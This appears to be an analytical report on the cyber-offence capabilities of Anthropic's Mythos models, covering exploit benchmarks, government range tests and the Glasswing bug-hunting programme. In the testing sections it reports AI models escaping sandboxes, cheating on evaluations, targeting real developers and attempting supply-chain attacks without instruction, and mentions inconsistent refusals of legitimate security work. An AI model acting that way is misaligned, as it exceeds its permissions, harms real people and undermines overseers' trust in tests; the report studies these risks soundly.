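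Fort replies that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because a good system can narrow the search, run cheap models over everything and filter out false alarms afterwards. Anthropic's set-up gives this some support, since it also ranked files, gave each copy of the model one file to examine and checked the reports at the end. The difference is that Anthropic's testers did not know which file held a flaw.

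AISLE's record on real software is better evidence for Fort's view than the experiment. In a later post, AISLE counted the publicly credited FreeBSD vulnerabilities from a single release cycle and found three each for itself and Anthropic. The counts are small, and both companies may have had unpublished findings, but AISLE had to find its flaws without anyone handing it the relevant code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* also reports a second replication, in which the firm Vidoc Security used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The article treats the two efforts as evidence that Mythos's abilities aren't exclusive to it, but doesn't dispute how well it performed overall.

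AISLE's challenge is weaker on exploits. The small models could discuss how someone might attack FreeBSD, most of them competently. But when Fort asked them to get round a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none reached the same solution. Several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort thinks this kind of creative engineering is what sets Mythos apart, but he suspects the gap would narrow if the small models could run code and try again. Epoch AI, which looked at about fifteen cyber benchmarks, likewise called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

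AISLE's objection applies only to the part of Anthropic's case about finding flaws. By April, a well-designed system could find serious flaws without Mythos, and some defenders were already doing so. But AISLE's experiment doesn't show that a small model could have produced the Firefox exploits or the ten takeovers in the crash test.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since released several stronger models and repeated some of the April tests. Its system card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives results for that model, its predecessor Mythos 5, and the less restricted Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off. The crash test now uses a different set of about 830 entry points, so its results cannot be compared with April's.

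| Model | Full Firefox 147 exploits in 250 attempts | Complete control in the new crash test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 181 | not comparable |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 17 |

Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of its Firefox attempts, so the test can measure almost no further improvement. Some of the gain could come from memory, a problem Anthropic was trying to avoid in April. Mozilla had patched these flaws before the April announcement, and Mythos 5.1 was trained on material up to June, so it may have read about the patches.

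In the new crash test, Mythos 5.1 found some kind of flaw in 78.7% of its runs, no improvement on Mythos 5 (80.0%) or Opus 5 (79.4%). Yet it reached complete control more than four times as often as Opus 5, so the danger from these models was still growing after their ability to find flaws had levelled off on this test. The models may have already found nearly all the flaws in this set of programs, as Amodei's remark about a limited supply of bugs would predict. It is equally possible that the remaining flaws are too hard for all three to find.

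A newer benchmark, ExploitBench, partly addresses the complaint about missing defences. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and leaves several of the engine's protections on, including its internal sandbox. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. The benchmark tests only one component rather than a whole browser, and the flaws were public, but it is much closer to real conditions than the Firefox test. Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known vulnerabilities. That result deserves less weight because the model under test also judged whether it had exploited the intended flaw.

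Despite these scores, Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two categories of cyber risk. The company says the model can give attackers meaningful help with known techniques but depends on people to carry out large operations. Anthropic says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability", but that the model is getting closer to the higher category, in which an AI could run an operation alone and invent new methods of attack.

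The five attacks Anthropic described in October go further than any of these benchmarks. In the Chrome attack, a single click by the user lets an attacker run code. The research model behind the five attacks was still unreleased, so by then Anthropic's public models were a poor guide to what its best model could do.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic had improved the model's ability to discover vulnerabilities, which had not improved in Mythos 5.1. The sandbox escapes in the headline are cases where the model breaks out of its test environment. An outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 do this to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

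The new model is also much cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price in April. If Anthropic calculated the OpenBSD cost at April's prices, the same thousand runs would now cost less than $6,400, assuming the new model used the same number of tokens.

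## Tests by governments and outside researchers

The first government results came in April 2026 from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests frontier models. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage its beginner exercises. AISI gives the same tasks to models from every major developer, so its results can be used to compare models across developers, unlike Anthropic's April tests, which covered only Claude models.

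### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which usually require ten or more years of experience. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The evaluation may have included few expert-level tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks AISI used to compare models in July, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, were at that level. If the number was similar in the Mythos Preview evaluation, solving one more task could change the percentage a lot.

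Capture-the-flag tasks also test one skill at a time, while a real break-in takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

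These attacks were cheap. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 at list prices. Mythos Preview's price was five times as high, which suggests about $425 per attempt. At a success rate of 3 in 10, each complete takeover would cost roughly $1,400.

But the range is a much easier target than most companies. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to find a way in. AISI also put vulnerabilities along the route, so every attempt has a path to the end. Above all, the network has no security staff watching for intruders and no software to detect or block them. A model isn't penalized for doing something that would set off an alarm, while at a real company that alarm might stop the attack.

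AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone has given it access. Many organisations have systems like that. AISI says its tests can't show whether the model could beat a well-defended system. It said in April that it would build ranges with active defenders, but in July its ranges still had none.

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more might do better. AISI's earlier paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that seven older models also did better with more tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

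AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss because no model had completed that range before.

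Anthropic gave its partners the newer version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's April figures therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Project Glasswing was using, which later caused confusion when people compared Mythos Preview with its rivals.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI measures length by estimating how long the task would take a human expert. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

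In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision sounds modest, but it makes a large difference over a year:

- **Doubling every eight months** multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A model line that starts at 16 minutes reaches 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two.
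- **Doubling every 4.7 months** multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. The same 16 minutes becomes 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress, and it warns against treating either trend as a forecast. By July it put the best models at roughly two hours under the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 had been out for less than ten months, so the best models had already passed the faster of the two one-year figures above. The comparison slightly overstates progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking even when it was new.

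AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for the period before Mythos holds up fairly well, although AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It fitted the curve to only a few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from the research non-profit METR, which uses different tasks to measure software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

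The figures for Mythos Preview are much less certain, because AISI had almost run out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Testers need to see where a model starts to fail before they can estimate its horizon, and these two models hardly failed.

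The rate also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July, AISI compared the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens with one of 50 million. At the higher limit, the horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to fourteen, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month figure, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and a year's progress would multiply the horizon by 17 instead of 5.9. This is a rough illustration, since the two trends cover different periods. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed low limit hides some progress. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

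### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

AISI's ranges test a whole attack on a poorly defended network. Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 more directly measure the ability that worried Anthropic most, which was building exploits for well-protected software.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that most earlier tests counted a crash as success, although a crash is only the beginning of an exploit. They divide exploitation into 16 capabilities on five levels. At the lowest level, the model gets the program to run the faulty code. At the next four, it has to trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside the sandbox, get outside the sandbox, and run code of its own choosing.

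Their test, which Anthropic later ran on Mythos 5.1, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine with its normal defences on. Each model received the vulnerable program and the patch, and had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. An automatic checker graded the results without an AI judge.

All nine models in the study could reach the faulty code in nearly every case. The eight publicly available models mostly stopped at the sandbox or well before it. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gained some control inside the sandbox for 12 flaws but never got outside it. Mythos Preview ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws.

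Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average, or about $25,000 for all 123, which works out to just under $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use. The comparison leaves out labour and the value of being first, but it gives an idea of how far Mythos Preview had cut the cost of this work.

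Some of these exploits may have come from published ones in the models' training data, but at least one result is hard to explain that way. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that Lee had once discussed with the researcher who wrote the flaw's original exploit. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique.

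*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's later run with Mythos 5.1 used 869. A model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. To succeed, the attack must also use the intended flaw. The standard defences are off in the main test.

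Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 with 120. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded with 54, and Opus 4.6 with 15. Many of the flaws cannot lead to a full attack. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded with about 27% of those. It was still adding successes when the researchers extended its time to six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after 30 minutes.

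The researchers turned the standard defences back on and repeated the successful tasks. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos Preview still succeeded with 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 with 21 of its 120, and GPT-5.4 with three. The other models succeeded with none.

Neither benchmark is fully independent of Anthropic. The company ran the Claude trials on ExploitBench and gave the academics the transcripts to verify. It also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had a file of instructions that other models did not get. A Claude model was the only judge of whether the attacks in those trials had used the intended flaw, while two judges assessed the attacks by other companies' models.

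The judging probably made little difference. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly approved 2 of 28 attacks that had used some other flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to close the gap with GPT-5.5. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was just as good

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public within weeks of the Mythos announcement. In AISI's tests, it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. Sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since a model anyone could use was about as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had restricted, and no catastrophe had followed.

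The argument needs the two models to be roughly equal, and whether they are depends on the test:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, version given to partners | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, version given to partners | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitGym, defences off, intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
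| ExploitGym, defences off, any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitBench, same tools for both models | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

GPT-5.5 compares most favourably with Mythos Preview when ExploitGym attacks by any route are counted. Both models often gave up on the flaw they had been given and broke in through a different one. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score to compare models on the same flaws. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, and by that standard GPT-5.5 was only 7% behind. It was also better at attacking the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

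GPT-5.5 fell much further behind when the defences were on, as they are on most real targets. On ExploitBench it completed an exploit for only one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool. The benchmark's public leaderboard later listed two for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reported average scores of 5.51 and 9.90 out of 16, respectively. Some of this gap may come from the set-up, because Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's ordinary public service, while Wang and colleagues had special access with the safeguards turned off.

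Those safeguards matter for the other half of the sceptics' argument. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every one of GPT-5.5's attempts, 88% of them before the model had taken any action. The public was therefore not using the unfiltered model that scored 120. A quiet few weeks after GPT-5.5's release is some evidence about a filtered product, but very little about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without filters. The filters can't have blocked everything, though, or Lee and Brumley could not have got as far as they did through the public service.

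This also gives the sceptics a better argument than their original one. OpenAI had found a way to sell a model with comparable skills by filtering what the public could do with it. Anthropic might have done the same in April, but it said it still needed to develop suitable safeguards, and it didn't release a filtered model of this class, Claude Fable 5, until June.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI tried to settle the argument in June by gathering all the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of cyber ability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

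The review also explains why informed people disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and those two were close. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the tests could show little difference between them.

The index is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months ahead for GPT-5.5, so the two overlap. Much of Mythos Preview's lead also comes from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges, and Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all of them except AISI's ranges. The results on those ranges also support Mythos Preview's lead, but there are only two ranges.

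Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a major advance in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the launch of Project Glasswing, but Anthropic's usage credits also paid for extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. No benchmark could show whether the increase came from the model's ability or the extra spending, because the existing tests of flaw-finding were too easy.

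A private test by XBOW, a security firm that Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview, suggests that the model had a small lead over GPT-5.5 in finding flaws. Mythos Preview found about 92% of them and GPT-5.5 about 88%, which XBOW reported as odds of about 11 to 1 and 7.5 to 1. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. XBOW was impressed by how well the model read code, but rated it only "mediocre" at judging whether a command was safe to run.

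XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced results as good as Mythos Preview's, or better, for less money. A company looking for flaws in its own code would therefore have lost little by using GPT-5.5, as long as OpenAI's filters didn't block the work.

The outside tests support Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

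### Later models and the trouble with testing them

Logan Graham, who leads the testing of Mythos at Anthropic, predicted in May that within a year the model would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer ones. The next model, Mythos 5, did not support this prediction. AISI tested it before its release in June, and Anthropic described the model's overall cyber scores as "only modestly above" those of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks designed by the security firm Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports further gains for Mythos 5.1, but these figures come from its own tests.

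In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend can score higher than its hacking skill deserves, so testers now have to read records of what it did as well as count its successes. In the ExploitGym tests, for example, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successful attacks used a flaw other than the one the researchers had set.

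Between 25 and 28 July, AISI made 122 attempts on two ranges with seven models, some of which went beyond the test. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those attempts, or about 8%, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, targeted real software developers. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

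The range scores had come from models instructed to attack simulated networks. In July, a model used some of the same skills against real people without being told to. Amodei had described a different danger over lunch, that hostile people might misuse such a model. The risk of a model attacking without instruction also makes testing harder, because a range that gives a model enough freedom to show its full ability may also let it cause harm outside the range.

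On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Three days later it described new security measures for its own tests and said more work remained. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in July.

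## What happened when software makers used the model

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account of using Mythos Preview on real code. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had found. Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). They fixed 423 security bugs in April, including those from other sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

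Mozilla's fixes are better evidence than Anthropic's own estimates, because its staff had to write, test and ship each one, and they had no reason to do that for false alarms. But the high-severity rating given to 180 bugs doesn't mean that each one would let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla gives a bug that rating when ordinary browsing could trigger it and it causes a dangerous kind of crash, and its engineers generally don't build an exploit to see whether an attack would work. Most of these bugs would also leave an attacker confined to the browser's sandbox, a barrier that Anthropic's Firefox 147 test left out.

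Anthropic points out that Mozilla fixed over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6, which had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. But after the earlier batch, Mozilla also built a search system that runs many copies of a model at once, tests each suspected bug and discards those it can't reproduce. Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of unknown flaws when it ran in that system. Mozilla doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the system.

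Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model's advantage was therefore speed and volume. That still matters a good deal, because one bug that AI models helped Mozilla find had been in the browser for 20 years.

### Cloudflare and the other partners

The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Cloudflare's own comments were less enthusiastic, and SecurityBrief US reported that the company still had to review a lot of noise by hand, especially in C and C++, the languages of much critical software. Both accounts can be true, because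 the model produces more reports than human testers do, so even a lower rate of false alarms can leave many to review.

Cloudflare also found that the model sometimes refused legitimate security work and then agreed to it after an unrelated change to the project. The company concluded that nobody should rely on such refusals to stop an attacker.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. That is an average of roughly 200 each, which fits Anthropic's statement that most partners had found hundreds. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

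The total is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say who rated the severities or how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. Cloudflare rated a fifth of its bugs high or critical, while Mozilla rated two-thirds of the Firefox 150 bugs high. If other partners' standards vary as much, adding up their results gives only a rough idea of the danger. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that Anthropic's public register never includes flaws that companies find and quietly fix in their own products.

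Some signs of the repairs are public. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft said its releases would keep getting larger for some time.

### The test on classified systems

On 23 June, an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems, some within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test jointly as part of Project Glasswing. The report appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

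Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing on 11 June that the model took only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The official was more cautious, saying that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws in the time it took to find them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

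Breaking into a system is very different from finding a flaw in it. The public evidence supports only the official's version, and only weakly, because it comes from one person who would not be named. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. The Associated Press did not report the number or severity of the flaws, or what access the model started with. In AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview started with a foothold inside the network, which made its task much easier, and the agencies may have given it one too.

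The event was also a test of the government's own defences. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that no outsider broke in. The basic story is believable because the NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. But the story adds little to what Mozilla and Cloudflare had shown in more detail.

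### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Open-source software offers a better view of what happens after the model finds something. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and on 22 May Anthropic published the results at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model suspected | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
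| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. Of the 1,752 reports they checked, they rejected 165 as false and found that another 493 described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. The remaining 1,094, or 62.4%, described real flaws that were as serious as the model had rated them.

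Anthropic then applied this 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports the model had rated high or critical. That gives about 3,870, so the company said it was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws in open-source code. People had confirmed only 1,094 of these. The rest is a projection that assumes the 4,450 unchecked reports were as reliable as the checked ones.

The unchecked reports may well have been worse, because Anthropic gives priority to the reports that look most serious. If their success rate were only half as high, at 31.2%, they would contain about 1,390 serious flaws, bringing the total to roughly 2,480. Anthropic's April claim of "thousands" would still hold, without counting anything the partners had found.

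The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model on 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed. By May, nearly nine times as many reports had been checked, and fewer than two-thirds of those the model had rated high or critical deserved either label. The early sample had evidently overstated the model's accuracy. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, cited by the security firm VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

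Some of the confirmed flaws were very serious. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it.

By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

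Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Much of the usual 90 days for a fix still remained. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. The reports were also adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. The company said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. But 86% of the bugs were still open, and the average presumably covers only bugs already fixed, which would leave out the slow ones.

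Later figures show that the 90-day period was not the main explanation. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches on 22 May. The 90 days for all of those flaws had run out by 20 August. On 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches in total, which would cover only 39% of the May flaws even if every patch had fixed one of them. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its counts, which could raise that share a little, and unannounced fixes could raise it further. Still, most of the flaws that maintainers knew about in May appear to have been open well after the deadline.

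### Checking and fixing become the hard part

After a flaw is found in open-source code, someone has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report. A maintainer then has to understand the report, design a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find, but people still did most of the later work, and their number hadn't grown. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

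In a June post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. The stages in the table help explain why there were so few patches, but his complaint about having to trust the company was reasonable.

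By 2 November, Anthropic had found 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside firms had checked 6,376 (17%) of them. The firms judged 6,009 to be real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of flaws checked this way. Some of the unreported flaws were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. Counting reports sent without an outside check, maintainers had received 5,087 from Anthropic and replied to 3,635.

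Anthropic responded in October with a free service that uses its strongest models to search a project's code and sends the results straight to the maintainers to check. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic describes this as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, and recognises that many projects are overwhelmed. This is a sensible offer for well-staffed projects, but for the others it only moves the backlog of unchecked reports from Anthropic's contractors to volunteers.

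### What maintainers and critics say

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, has had disappointing results. In May he said that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" Mythos findings to one low-severity flaw. On 6 November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity flaws and nine were still undecided. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made publicly, because its maintainers were receiving an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

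Curl rejected 19 of the 25 reports it had decided on, while the outside firms had rejected fewer than 6% of the findings they reviewed. Much of the difference probably comes from what each was counting. The curl reports came through Anthropic's scanner, without the human check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding also counts as real if someone had already reported the bug or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A maintainer may consider such a report accurate but still a waste of time. The curl results do show how much the human check had been filtering out, though 25 decisions from one project are too few to show how the scanner does elsewhere.

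Other projects have done better. Mozilla's engineers write that AI-generated bug reports were mostly "unwanted slop" only months earlier, and that this changed completely as the models and the engineers' methods improved. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported in October that Claude's findings across 25 projects had led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines.

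The harshest audit is Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). He found that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813, while the number marked "fixed" in its ledger rose by only 15, from 202 to 217. He also counted 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

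Garrity is right that repairs are far behind discoveries, but some of his numbers exaggerate the problem:

- **Fixes.** Cornelißen points out that the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch.
- **Duplicates.** The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic uses the label for repeats among its own findings. That is a different failing, and an irritating one for maintainers, because the company had already reported many of the repeats.
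- **Catalogue entries.** One CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla put 316 bugs from Firefox 150 under just three, so a count of entries can badly understate the work.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the dispute. So does Cornelißen, who runs a small AI bug-hunting scheme. The scheme cross-checks every finding and sends the maintainer a way to reproduce the flaw. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It is far smaller than Anthropic's scheme, but its fix rate suggests that maintainers act on reports when the reports are few and well prepared.

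Repairs also go faster when the finder owns the code. In its first three weeks, Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to companies for checking their own programs, helped customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. It was using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. It has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

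### Why a patch can help an attacker

A patch puts anyone who has not installed it at risk, because an attacker can use the changed code to find the flaw.

Anthropic's security team measured how quickly Mythos could write exploits for known flaws. They gave it flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that had become public in January and February, too recently to be in its training data, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The model produced its first trial exploit for Windows within 31 minutes. It crashed the system with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Anthropic ran this test itself, and crashing a system is much less serious than taking control of it. Even so, the model would have to be a hundred times slower before installing updates once a month looked safe.

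Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This helps less than it used to, because Firefox is open source and both people and models can read the code changes. A programme that produces thousands of patches therefore also helps attackers find flaws they can use against people who haven't updated.

Installing patches faster is one remedy, but Cloudflare argues in *Defend against frontier cyber models* that it matters more to design systems so that a single flaw does little damage. Mozilla made such a change to Firefox after researchers found several ways out of the browser's sandbox that relied on the same weakness. Its engineers changed the design to block all escapes of that kind. When they later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried that route many times and failed.

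### Known flaws and undiscovered ones

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought from the beginning that Anthropic was solving the wrong problem. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune in April. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that Lindner didn't think Mythos changed anything. Lindner added that it would do little about attackers who trick employees into letting them in.

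In May, Amodei said there were only so many bugs to find. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, agreed, calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders could "finally find them all".

Lindner was talking about flaws that companies already know about, while Amodei and Holley were talking about flaws that nobody has found yet. Finding a bug only adds it to the known flaws. For Amodei's hope to come true, developers have to fix those flaws faster than models find new ones, and users have to install the fixes.

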